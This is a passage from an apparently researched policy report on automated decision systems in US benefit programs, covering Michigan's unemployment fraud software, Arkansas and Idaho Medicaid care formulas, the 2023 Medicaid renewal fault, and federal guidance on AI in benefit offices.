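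1. Before deciding that it has overpaid someone, the state must investigate. It must contact the person promptly and allow a reasonable time to answer and present evidence.
2. State staff must independently verify any computer match. They need a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and a second database does not count.
3. If the claimant's account conflicts with other information, the state must go back to the claimant, explain the conflict and allow a rebuttal.
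4. For matches with a federal database, the person gets 30 days to respond unless a statute or regulation sets another period. A state law can set seven days.
5. The state must send a written decision with the facts, the reason, the legal basis, the possible penalties and instructions for appealing.
6. The state must keep paying a person whom it has already found eligible until it decides otherwise. If a match arrives on a Tuesday, the state has until Friday of the following week to decide or pay.
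7. The state cannot start recovering money before it has made an official decision. If its law allows people to ask for a waiver, it generally has to let them ask first.
8. An agency employee must decide whether someone committed fraud, because the decision depends on credibility and intent. A computer may not decide it.

The 30-day period comes from the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which applies to federal benefit programs. The Department of Health and Human Services runs the new-hire directory and requires states to accept the act's terms for their own programs before they can search it. The federal government attached this condition to data instead of money, and enforcing it would be awkward because the Labor Department requires states to use the directory.

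The U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1* answers questions from states, including one about income-spreading. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplies weekly earnings, a quarterly total is not enough to establish an overpayment. A state may divide earnings evenly across a pay period of up to a month, but only after trying again to get the weekly figures from both. Under this rule, the woman in the example would have owed nothing unless she or her employer had confirmed wages for the weeks she claimed.

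The answers also allow software to decide that someone was overpaid, without finding fraud, if the state has properly notified the claimant, the claimant has not replied, and the employer has supplied enough information to determine the amount for each week. A worker who misses the notice can therefore owe a debt that no employee has reviewed, though it carries no fraud penalty.

In another answer, about vendors, the department declined to say in advance whether any product met the requirements, even for a project it was funding. It offered technical help but kept the power to find a violation after the vendor had started or finished the work. Medicaid's prior approval process at least requires a federal official to review the plan for a system before the state spends the higher federal match on it.

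### What the letter changed

Michigan's agency had already ended the practice before the Department of Labor issued Program Letter 01-16, but the letter gave lawyers and members of Congress a clear federal text to cite. It also removed the most obvious excuse for a state that wanted to try something similar. The department still listed the letter as active in August 2026 (U.S. Department of Labor, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16*).

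There is much less evidence of monitoring. The letter asked states to review their laws and procedures, tell their staff and make any necessary changes, but it set no deadline and did not ask for a report. In June 2016 the U.S. Department of Labor issued the *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefit Operations Self-Assessment Tool* (2016), a questionnaire for states with questions on whether the new-hire matches were automated and how often they ran. A state could answer those accurately and still be spreading quarterly wages across weeks. The most demanding federal check was the joint review of Michigan's cases, which took place more than a year after the system had stopped.

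Other states seem to have avoided automated fraud findings, perhaps more from fear of litigation than because of the letter. Participants in a 2025 panel held by The Century Foundation, a think tank, thought the Michigan experience and the lawsuits that followed had discouraged states. Michigan has not solved the problem that MiDAS was supposed to address. Its agency reported that about 21 percent of payments were wrong in 2025, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*.

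### Pandemic fraud and identity checks

MiDAS looked for real workers who had misreported their earnings, but in 2020 states faced criminals who claimed benefits in other people's names. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) blames a "perfect storm" of underfunded agencies, old computers, record numbers of claims and temporary programs with weaker controls. The payment error rate in the regular program reached 18.71 percent in 2021 and 21.52 percent in 2022. Benefit Accuracy Measurement did not cover the temporary programs, but a one-time federal review put the rate for one of them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, at 18.53 percent.

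Estimates of the fraud vary widely. GAO put it between $100 billion and $135 billion for April 2020 to May 2023. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2026), which wants stricter controls, cites only the upper figure. ID.me, which sells identity checks to states, claimed in 2021 that the loss was $400 billion, and a House committee report later called its claims baseless. An agency choosing a fraud tool in those years could easily have relied on a loss estimate from the company selling the tool.

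The U.S. Department of Labor offered states $100 million to fight pandemic fraud in August 2020 and later added money for identity verification (*Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 28-20, Change 1*). In 2023 it offered up to $200 million more for identity checks, fraud detection and the recovery of overpayments, in a letter that required some measures and strongly recommended others (U.S. Department of Labor).

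Federal officials attached procedural conditions. When an automated system casts doubt on someone's identity, the state must give notice, allow the person to supply information, and issue a written decision, according to the U.S. Department of Labor letter on identity verification. The notice must also warn that a person who fails to respond may lose benefits and have to repay all benefits already received. For earnings matches, the department had earlier held that a missed reply could stop current payments but could not by itself prove that past ones were wrong. The stricter rule makes sense for an impostor, who will never reply, but the state can't distinguish an impostor from a real worker who missed the notice after moving or losing a phone, and that worker may owe months of benefits.

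Many states hired ID.me to verify claimants' identities. A claimant photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software scored how similar the two faces were. Someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. A higher minimum stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine claimants, who then have to prove their identity another way, often by waiting for a video call with a company employee.

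The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were white. That error lets impostors through. The error that locks out genuine claimants also varied between groups, but less. In March 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that states' use of facial recognition contractors could give some groups worse access to benefits, and that states had to protect the biometric data the contractors collected. Officials had planned in 2021 to issue guidance for states to test for bias and offer another way to prove identity, but a rejected claimant could not rely on guidance that was only planned. Benefit Accuracy Measurement would miss many of the people affected, because someone who gives up at the selfie step may never receive a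 denial for the state to sample.

### The equitable access letter and its withdrawal

In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Labor tried to make access to benefits part of program integrity. Its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-24* (2023) told states that wrongful denials were a form of wrong payment and that states should look for them as carefully as for overpayments. The letter noted that 23.5 percent of unemployed workers received benefits in the third quarter of 2022, down from 40.1 percent twenty years earlier.

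The letter combined existing duties with advice. Merit staff had to decide claims and determine overpayments. States had to offer a telephone or in-person alternative to the website. They also had to analyze whether claimants of different races, ages, sexes and other groups succeeded at different rates, and investigate whether discrimination had caused any statistically significant difference. The department advised states to build in points where an employee could take over a case from the software.

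In one example, similar to the problems in Michigan, a form about wages that a person earned more than a year earlier opens with the question "Are you working full time?" The claimant, who now has a job, answers yes, and the agency wrongly concludes that she was working while on benefits. The badly worded question causes the error without any fraud model, and the employee or computer that decides the case next relies on the wrong information.

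The U.S. Department of Labor rescinded the letter during the 2026 fiscal year, according to a department list. The same list includes a letter removing language from older guidance to match Executive Order 14148, in which President Trump revoked many of his predecessor's policies. The rescission did not repeal the merit-staff requirement or the regulations on nondiscrimination and data analysis that the rescinded letter had summarized, so a state that drops its demographic analysis is still breaking a rule. But states no longer have the document that gathered these duties and connected them to software, and they have reason to think that federal reviewers care less about the duties.

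### AI tools in use now

New Hampshire has described its plans in more detail than most states. Michael Burke, who runs its unemployment bureau, told the 2025 panel that the state planned eight uses of AI, all meant to support employees. Software would answer claimants' questions and compile the records for appeals. An "adjudication assistant", then in testing, would gather better information at the start of a claim so staff could decide it faster. The state stops a model from learning once it goes live so its answers don't drift from agency policy. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that by mid-2026 officials were working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information when they start a claim.

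Burke suggested using AI to pick out fraud cases for investigation and to search old data for patterns that staff had missed. Other panelists mentioned signs that a computer finds more easily than a person, such as the same password on many claims. These methods suit identity theft much better than disputes about earnings. A password shared by 200 claims is strong evidence of a single organized fraud, but a quarterly wage total is weak evidence about any particular week, however powerful the software.

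No federal rule specifically addresses AI in unemployment insurance. Program Letter 01-16 applies to any automated system, so an AI model may flag a claimant but may not find fraud. Merit staff still have to decide contested claims, and the rules on notice, hearings and discrimination apply whatever software a state uses. But the letter was written when automated systems used logic trees. An employee whose AI assistant summarizes the evidence, proposes the relevant law and drafts the decision is still formally in charge, but the letter sets no accuracy standard for the assistant and does not require states to test it. In the Michigan cases that employees handled, they accepted many wrong findings from a far cruder system, which suggests that these gaps matter a great deal. Some panelists wanted new guidance to separate the tasks a machine can do from those that need human judgment.

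Investigators in the department's existing review record how a claimant filed and who was responsible for an error, but the form for paid claims has no field for whether software recommended the decision. Adding one would let the department compare error rates with and without AI, though it would need to pool data from several states or years. For example, if a state used an AI assistant in a third of the 450 denials it samples and 15 percent of those AI-assisted denials were wrong, the margin of error on that rate would be nearly six percentage points.

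## Medicaid care formulas and automatic renewals, 2011 to 2026

While Michigan was automating fraud findings, Medicaid agencies in Idaho and Arkansas began using new formulas to decide how much help disabled people could have at home. Both states cut people's care and lost in court. CMS had some authority over both programs, but the cuts stopped only after recipients sued. In 2023, about 420,000 people lost Medicaid coverage because of a fault in many states' renewal software. CMS intervened in that case because it could cite a regulation that the software violated.

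### Arkansas's tiers of home care

Medicaid pays for people with severe disabilities to live in institutions such as nursing homes. A state can ask CMS for a waiver to pay for help at home instead, and the waiver sets the terms of the program. Arkansas had one waiver for elderly people and another for younger adults with physical disabilities, and nurses used their own judgment to set each person's hours of help. Legal Aid of Arkansas put the weekly maximum at 48 hours in the first program and 56 in the second, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018.

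In January 2016 the state merged the two programs into one, ARChoices, and gave the decision to an algorithm known as Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs:

1. The state assessed the person with an electronic questionnaire, recording diagnoses and answers about daily needs.
2. The algorithm used that information to place the person in a group.
3. The group determined the weekly hours. Most people got fewer than 40. Those who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding, could get more.

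Nurses could no longer award more help than a person's group allowed, even if they thought the person needed it. In a 2016 order, federal judge D.P. Marshall Jr. named two people whose care the state had reduced that year. The two were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease.

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce the old maximum of 56 hours a week to about 32. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the state from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November.

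In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone, on procedural grounds. State law required the agency to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it, and its notice had not explained how the method of assessment would change or why that mattered. The state could bring the algorithm back by giving proper notice. Instead it tried an emergency rule, which legislators approved the same week. Griffen suspended that rule and held the agency in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

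The agency then said it had no lawful way to assess anyone. By June it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue yearly assessments in a program that served 8,800 people. Legal Aid said the easy answer was to let nurses decide again.

### What federal approval required

Arkansas asked CMS whether it could do that. CMS official George Failla replied by email that it could not, because the waiver named an assessment process, CMS had approved no other, and CMS "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The Arkansas Department of Human Services similarly writes on its website that CMS approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours.

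A federal condition applied to the Arkansas algorithm and helped keep it in place. The federal government paid about 70 percent of the program's cost, and state officials said it could withhold the money if Arkansas departed from the waiver. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, disputed Failla's reading. He said that no federal regulation required an algorithm, and that before 2016 Arkansas had used an electronic assessment but let nurses decide the hours of care. He also doubted that Failla knew all the facts, because the state's letter to Failla had been "very short and slanted".

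CMS had a sensible reason to want an objective tool, because two nurses can give the same person different hours, while a fixed method treats similar people alike. But a formula can also give everyone with the same answers too few hours. Failla objected to the nurses' discretion, and the condition he cited concerned the kind of method a state used. Arkansas would have found it harder to justify the algorithm under a requirement that the hours meet people's needs.

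The state then adopted the rule through the ordinary process. In September 2018 a legislative subcommittee let it through, although two health committees had recommended against it. The subcommittee's chairman told disabled people who had testified that the algorithm was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The agency hoped to start a replacement the following year that would allow more flexibility in awarding hours. An agency official said any change before then would need CMS's approval.

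### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gave each of the roughly 3,600 adults in its program for people with developmental disabilities a yearly budget that capped the cost of their services. In July 2011 the state changed the budget formula, and many budgets fell. Its notices gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeals court ruling. The plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42 percent in their complaint, which Courthouse News published.

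Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the federal district court explained the formula in detail in his 2016 ruling, *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor working for a state contractor visited the person, spoke with a guardian or relative, and filled in a form of about six pages. For using the toilet, for example, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The software gave every answer a dollar value and added them all to a starting amount:

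budget = starting amount + the sum of the values for each answer

For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12. It subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94. Her other answers then raised or lowered that figure.

A formula of this kind depends on the records that the state uses to set the values. Idaho started with 3,512 and lost most of them:

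- It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong.
- Another 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems.
- More than 18 percent of those left had missing or unbelievable information, including a budget of $24 million for one person.
- A further 243 had incomplete totals for the services Medicaid had paid for.
- The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, because the others lacked assessment data.

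Idaho built the tool on about 21 percent of its original records. Winmill's figure, that 66 percent of the sample went unused, seems to leave out the 1,300 records that the state discarded at the start. Idaho argued that the final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. Even a large enough sample can mislead if the missing records differ from the rest. The area around Caldwell was underrepresented because the way its records were kept had changed, and the state's analyst called the shortfall a "substantial difference".

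State officials estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 percent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, too small a budget. Before the state abolished its procedure for reconsidering budgets, employees had raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. That figure overstates the overall error rate, since people were more likely to request a review if their budget seemed low, but Idaho had no better one. The state knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but hadn't done it, and it had never counted how many people's budgets were insufficient. A program manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

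An appeal was unlikely to correct a bad budget. The first reviewer could raise the budget only for reasons of "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. Participants who were refused were not told why. At the hearing that followed, the officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Participants also could not use the scoring booklet behind the assessment as evidence, because the publisher held the copyright and the state kept the booklet out of hearings. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian to help them.

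Winmill held that all this violated due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before taking away something a person is entitled to. The appeals court had already decided that participants had a property interest in their benefits. Courts decide which procedures are fair by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Here the loss was serious, mistakes were common, and written standards might save the state money by shortening hearings. Apart from the procedural violation, Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving the tool and testing it regularly, defining "health and safety", disclosing the scoring booklet, and ensuring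 that everyone who appealed had a competent helper.

Idaho needed CMS approval to change the program. The state ran the tool for years without checking how many people it shortchanged, so federal approval evidently did not require such a check.

### Idaho's replacement

In January 2017 Winmill approved a settlement that called for a new tool, with a goal of finishing it in two years. Idaho missed that goal, then missed the June 2022 deadline he set. In March 2025 the court held the state in contempt (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025).

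The order describes a federal condition that protected people while delaying a better system. Idaho had accepted extra Medicaid money under the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, on condition that it maintain its existing support for home care. According to the state, CMS then required it to run the old and new assessments side by side until that condition expired in March 2024. Idaho decided that two assessments would be too much for participants and postponed the new one. The plaintiffs said CMS would have let the state go ahead if it gave people the higher of the two budgets. Winmill didn't accept that the condition had made compliance impossible, because Idaho had neither looked for money to run both assessments nor asked him for more time.

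The second obstacle was secrecy. The publisher of the new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, refused to let participants see its manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that the state could not set budgets with a tool while hiding its manual. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court as saying that this plan "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had evaluated the tool before the state chose it, but nobody had thought to ask whether the manual was public. A January 2026 paper in the records of the Idaho Legislature dates the turning point earlier, to late spring 2022, when the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns about the model.

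Winmill called the contempt finding a close call because the state had worked hard on the replacement, but he ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. By then a special master, Ruby Moore, was helping both sides choose another tool, and Idaho still had not chosen one in September 2025. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* states that each participant will receive the highest budget they have had since July 2011 until a new system is ready. The lawsuit reversed the 2011 cuts fairly early, but more than fourteen years after they were made, it had not produced a usable formula.

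### The renewal fault

Medicaid agencies must check each year whether a person still qualifies. Federal regulations require them to try an automatic renewal first, using data they already hold, such as state wage records. If the data show that the person qualifies, the state renews the coverage without asking the person for anything. Otherwise, it sends a form, gives most people at least 30 days to return it, and may ask only for information it needs. A person who doesn't reply loses coverage for a "procedural" reason, even if they still qualify.

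Automatic renewal became much more important in 2023. During the pandemic, Congress had paid states a higher matching rate for keeping everyone enrolled, and enrollment had grown from about 64 million to 86 million. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, enacted in December 2022, let states resume removing people on April 1, 2023. It also required states to send CMS monthly figures on renewals and removals through June 2024. A state that failed to report could lose part of its federal match. If a state broke the renewal rules, CMS could demand a corrective action plan and fine the state if it did not submit the plan or carry it out.

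That August, CMS learned that many states' computer systems were testing eligibility by household instead of by person. Suppose a mother with two children earns 160 percent of the poverty level, in a state that covers adults up to 133 percent and children up to 255 percent, the national median for children. She got a raise during the pandemic and stayed enrolled because the state could not remove her. The state's wage data show that she earns too much but that both children still qualify. A correct system would renew the children and write to the mother about her own case. The faulty systems could not renew the whole family, so they sent a form asking about all three. If she didn't return it, perhaps because she knew that she no longer qualified, they dropped the children too.

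On August 30, 2023, CMS wrote to every state in CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). It rested its case on regulations that require a decision for "each individual", and told states with the fault to do four things immediately:

1. Stop removing the affected people for procedural reasons.
2. Restore coverage, back to the date it ended, for everyone the fault had removed. A state that could not tell which members of a household it had wronged had to restore the whole household.
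3. Fix the system.
4. Protect people until the fix was ready, for instance by checking families by hand, pausing renewals, or extending the affected people's coverage for up to a year.

States had until September 13 to report the problem and their plans to fix it, or to confirm that they had tested their systems and found nothing wrong. A state that did not act could lose its temporary pandemic match, be placed under a corrective action plan and be fined. CMS also offered to pay 90 percent of the cost of the repairs.

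Many states had not known that they had to check each person separately. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, wrote on the same day that the issue "has not emerged previously". Illinois officials later said they had not understood federal guidance to require this, and the state had programmed its system to check by household.

### What the repair achieved

GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) reports that 29 states had the fault. One fixed it before anyone lost coverage. The other 28 had dropped about 420,000 children and adults, and CMS officials told GAO that the states had reinstated all of them by January 2024. Two states each dropped more than 50,000 people, while 15 each dropped fewer than 5,000. This remedy was much faster than any the courts in Idaho or Arkansas could offer, but backdated coverage did little for people who had gone without treatment in the autumn of 2023.

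Fixing the software took longer. In April 2024, more than seven months after the letter, some states had permanent fixes while others were still renewing family members by hand. CMS officials said that system changes could require new purchases and could cause errors during the largest round of renewals the program had ever run.

The household fault was one of several. Twenty-six states did not attempt automatic renewal for some groups, often elderly and disabled people whose files were in older computer systems. Nineteen did not accept renewal forms in all the required ways. Texas wrongly removed about 100,000 people because of other system errors, such as miscounting the months of coverage due to women after childbirth. A defect in California kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have been removed. GAO later reported that 27 million people, about a third of those enrolled, lost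 coverage after renewals resumed. The 420,000 were less than 2 percent of that total.

GAO's main criticism was that states had been breaking long-standing rules without CMS noticing. Most of the problems CMS found in early 2023 were older than the pandemic. CMS had been paying most of the cost of these eligibility systems and reviewing them throughout, and its officials told GAO they were now working to align those reviews with the eligibility rules. Testers would have caught the household fault if they had entered an invented family in which only the children qualified, left the form unanswered and checked who kept coverage. The monthly figures alone could not have revealed it, because they combined wrongly dropped children with everyone else who did not return a form.

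GAO wrote that CMS had learned useful lessons but, as of April 2024, had not written them down or decided when to put them into practice. GAO recommended that CMS do both, and HHS agreed. CMS has extended the reporting beyond June 2024, when the legal requirement ended.

Only one state had lost federal money under the 2022 law by April 2024. CMS cut Nevada's match that March because the state had not reported complete data on its call centers. No state had paid a penalty for removing eligible people, and CMS had generally not asked for formal corrective action plans. Officials described the work as a partnership. It is hard to tell how much the threat of penalties contributed to the repairs, since the states' own directors said they wanted to keep eligible children covered and CMS was paying for most of the work. Missing data is far easier to penalize than a wrong decision, because CMS can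 prove it without investigating individual cases.

Once CMS had found the fault, it was unusually easy to correct because the rule was clear, every state could test for the violation, and the remedy was to restore people's coverage. CMS had no comparable rule to cite against Idaho's formula. A state can dispute for years whether a $30,000 budget is enough for a particular woman, because that is a matter of degree.

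### Who can enforce a condition when Washington does not

Most of the pressure on Idaho and Arkansas came from people with disabilities and their lawyers. Their main federal tool is section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets a person sue state officials for violating rights under the Constitution or federal law. In 1980 the Supreme Court held in *Maine v. Thiboutot* that section 1983 covers all federal statutes, including those that attach conditions to funding. Later decisions narrowed this by requiring a person to show that Congress created an individual right, not just that it meant the law to benefit people like her.

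*Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023) preserved private suits under section 1983 to enforce federal funding laws. The Supreme Court allowed a suit over the Federal Nursing Home Reform Act, which gives nursing home residents, among other things, a "right to be free from" certain treatment. *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* ruled out most such suits. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from Medicaid in 2018 because its clinics performed abortions. The organization and a patient, Julie Edwards, sued under a clause that lets Medicaid patients get care from any qualified provider. The lower courts sided with them, and did so again after the Supreme Court told them to reconsider the case in light of *Talevski*, as Midpage recounts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges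 to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, the clause creates no right that a private person can enforce under section 1983.

Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on *Pennhurst*, which treats spending laws as contracts. On this view, a state that takes federal money knows it owes something to the federal government, but it should not face suits from anyone else unless Congress has unmistakably warned it. *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* (2026), a critical article in the Harvard Civil Rights–Civil Liberties Law Review Forum, argues that the Court's decision in effect overruled *Thiboutot* for spending laws, because hardly any of them use the word "right". It also argues that the justices never explained why the existing test, which they already called demanding, gave states too little warning.

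The article's main example is a Medicaid clause that requires states to provide assistance "with reasonable promptness to all eligible individuals". Before *Medina*, every federal appeals court that ruled on the clause let people sue over at least part of it. Those rulings relied on features of the text, such as mandatory wording and a focus on individuals, that the Supreme Court has now found insufficient. The clause would have been a natural basis for a suit by the mother in the example above, whose children lost coverage although the state had proof that they qualified. Appeals courts have not yet settled how much of the right to sue survives, but at least one has declined to follow the leading older decision. If the critics are right, families like hers will depend on CMS to notice the fault.

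Recipients can still sue under the Constitution, since *Medina* concerned rights under a spending statute. Winmill's ruling on Idaho's formula rested on due process, and recipients can bring the same claim against a state that cuts their care with an unexplained calculation. Due process protects less than the Medicaid rules do. A state could send the mother a clear notice that she had not returned her form, offer her a hearing, and still have broken the automatic renewal rule by sending the form at all. The Idaho plaintiffs also argued that cuts threatened to push them into institutions, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Winmill wouldn't decide that for everyone at once, because the risk depended on each person's condition and what other help was available.

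Arkansas's recipients won under state administrative law, which helps only where a state has skipped a step in making its rules. Opponents can also sue over the federal rules. In one such case, a Massachusetts judge is considering who counts as too medically frail for the Medicaid work requirements that take effect in January, according to Law360's *'Substantially Impaired' Main Topic Of Medicaid Rule Hearing*.

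Private lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to govern software, and a ruling may bind only one state. By 2016 the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay because the plaintiffs were winning. After thirteen years on the case, Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements to reform a whole state department. The order that barred Idaho from keeping its assessment manual secret required nothing of other states, though the ACLU of Idaho reported in 2023 that 20 states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment. CMS could require all of them to disclose the manual, just as it reached every state at once over renewals. It would need a rule that clearly required disclosure, and after *Medina* it might be the only party able to enforce that rule.

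## The first federal rules for AI in benefit offices, 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. One part dealt with the kind of software that had cut people's care in Idaho and Arkansas. It gave the Secretary of Agriculture 180 days to issue guidance to states on "automated or algorithmic systems" in benefit programs and told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to publish a plan on the same subject.

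The order's guidance for the nutrition programs was meant to give eligible people as much access as possible and have states respect the merit-staff rule. It should identify when a state had to notify the Secretary about a system and when people could appeal to a human reviewer. Programs should be able to audit the logic behind an individual decision and analyze whether a system's results were equitable. The goals for HHS were similar and included regular checks for unjust denials. This part of the order did not give the Department of Labor a similar task, so it called for no equivalent guidance on unemployment insurance.

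### The documents of April 29, 2024

USDA (2024) issued a framework for its 16 nutrition programs on the same day that HHS (2024) issued a plan for the public benefits it funds. Both documents give their strictest advice on "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, such as whether they get benefits. This includes tools that recommend a denial to a caseworker as well as tools that issue the denial themselves. Long passages of the documents match almost word for word, but HHS softened many of the verbs.

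| Protection | USDA framework | HHS plan |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | States should tell people prominently that they are using AI and how it contributes to outcomes | HHS strongly encourages plain-language notice |
| Human alternative | States should let people opt out of public-facing AI where practicable, but not out of fraud detection | HHS encourages an opt-out |
| Testing | States should test for biased results before use, every year, and after any significant change | HHS strongly encourages the same schedule |
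| Human review | A trained person should validate each recommended denial or cut | HHS encourages clear procedures for human oversight |
| Explanation | States must explain an adverse decision to the person affected | HHS strongly encourages states to notify people whom a decision harms |
| Appeal | States must offer appeals under program rules, and a human should hear the first one | HHS strongly encourages a way to appeal |

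HHS wrote that its recommendations were "not mandatory". A state had to notify HHS about an AI tool, or get its approval, only if an existing rule required it. HHS also postponed one of the order's main questions, the right to appeal to a human reviewer because of automation, which it listed among the topics it might clarify over the next twelve months.

USDA's framework also consists mostly of recommendations. When USDA uses "must" about explanations and appeals, it is largely restating duties that apply to any SNAP decision, with or without AI. The strictest provision bars a state from using an AI tool if an evaluation finds inaccurate or biased results. But USDA says only that states "should" do the evaluation, so a state that never tested its tool would never trigger the ban.

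USDA gave firmer instructions to its own program offices. They had to set up processes for overseeing AI and seek to extend notice and approval requirements to every rights-impacting use, as far as the law allowed. Extending those requirements would have turned the advice into conditions.

The framework is strongest on human review, which had failed in Michigan when employees accepted many of the fraud system's mistakes. Under the framework, if an AI tool recommends ending benefits for 200 households overnight, a caseworker should check each recommendation, not just confirm that the batch ran. Staff who use a tool to calculate benefits should know how to do the calculation without it. States should also watch employees at work and stop using the tool if employees approve its recommendations without proper scrutiny.

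USDA's definition of AI, taken from a White House memo, excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which leaves out a lot of harmful software. Michigan's MiDAS, which used a fixed logic tree, would not have counted as AI, but Idaho's budget formula probably would have, because the state derived its dollar values statistically from past records. USDA and HHS strongly encouraged states to apply the same principles to software that isn't AI.

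### The SNAP automation memo

The Food and Nutrition Service had already given SNAP agencies stricter instructions. Its memo on automation, the source of the New Mexico examples, came out on January 10, 2024, more than three months before the framework. It divides tools into three tiers:

| What the state must do | Which tools |
|---|---|
| Notify the Service of a major change | Bots that follow fixed rules and do work already open to the eligibility system or to contractors, along with the other tools on the memo's list of state examples |
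| Get approval before use | AI, and any other advanced automation that is not on the list |
| Get a waiver or a demonstration project | Unlisted tools that would depart from SNAP regulations (waiver) or from the statute (demonstration project) |

The state examples in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo all fall under the notice requirement. Georgia uses a bot to prepare recertifications, the periodic checks on whether households still qualify, but only for households that have sent electronic documents for everything they reported. The bot enters the information, compares it with what the eligibility system already holds and flags any mismatch. A merit worker then reviews the case and makes the decision.

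In Illinois, a bot fully processes a household's periodic report if it shows no change. If the report is incomplete or something has changed, the bot creates a task for a merit worker.

Texas has gone furthest. Its bot compares the eligibility system with death records from the state and the Social Security Administration. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action, which warns that benefits will end. The Service could reasonably accept a process that starts without an employee's judgment because the rule is so narrow, but if the death record is wrong, the recipient must notice the letter and contest it.

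The approval requirement covers machine learning as well as technologies that use logic to flag a case for review beyond the standard process. A SNAP agency that wanted to use fixed rules to pick out suspicious households, as Michigan did with unemployment claims, would therefore need approval, although the April framework would not have treated such a tool as AI.

A state that asks for approval must explain:

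- how the design and use of the tool reduce potential bias;
- how it will affect people's access to the program;
- how it will affect the duties of merit staff;
- how it will affect system security and privacy;
- how it will affect equitable administration of the program;
- how the state will audit an individual action by the tool when someone appeals;
- how the state will monitor the tool's accuracy and equity over time.

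The requirement to audit individual actions would have helped the people MiDAS accused, who could not find out why the computer had flagged them. But the list requires states to submit only descriptions, not test results, and the Service set no maximum error rate. In its April framework, USDA suggested that states and the Service agree on acceptable levels of accuracy before a tool goes into use, but the Service did not add this to the revised memo.

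States have also had trouble telling how demanding the approval process is. The memo's opening paragraph mentions only notices and waivers, which supports APHSA's reading that any AI needs a waiver or a demonstration project. But the later section on AI calls for "review and approval" and reserves waivers for tools that conflict with the regulations or the statute. A demonstration project requires a robust evaluation and cost neutrality (it must not raise the program's costs), which is a heavy burden for an office that wants software to summarize its policy manual.

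### What changed in February 2025

The Service reissued the memo on February 24, 2025, five weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions shows few changes of substance:

- In 2024 the Service cited Executive Order 14110, with its eight policies and principles, among its reasons for requiring approval. In 2025 it removed the order.
- The 2024 reasons included equity. The 2025 reasons are responsible innovation, support for American workers, civil rights, privacy and risk management.
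- The USDA Food and Nutrition Service added to each page the notice that guidance lacks the force of law.
- The phrase "use machine learning as AI" became "use machine learning".

The definitions, the state examples and the required contents of a request stayed the same. Officials removed the word "equity" from their reasons, but states still have to explain how a tool affects equitable administration and how they will monitor its equity.

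### How many states have reported

The Service reviews each notice of a major change to decide whether the change qualifies. If it does, the Service sends a letter of acknowledgment that tells the state what to report, according to USDA's 2026 *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the paperwork. A state doesn't have to wait for the letter before it starts, but USDA strongly advises waiting.

The state then reports every quarter, from the quarter before the change until a year after full implementation. The reports contain monthly figures on how the state processes applications, with separate figures for households that include an elderly or disabled person. The Service can use them to compare performance before and after the change, a comparison it lacked when Texas and Indiana outsourced their offices. It can see from the figures whether more people waited too long for a decision, but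 not whether the decisions were right. The Service can ask for more data, such as figures on payment accuracy, but expects to do so for only one state a year.
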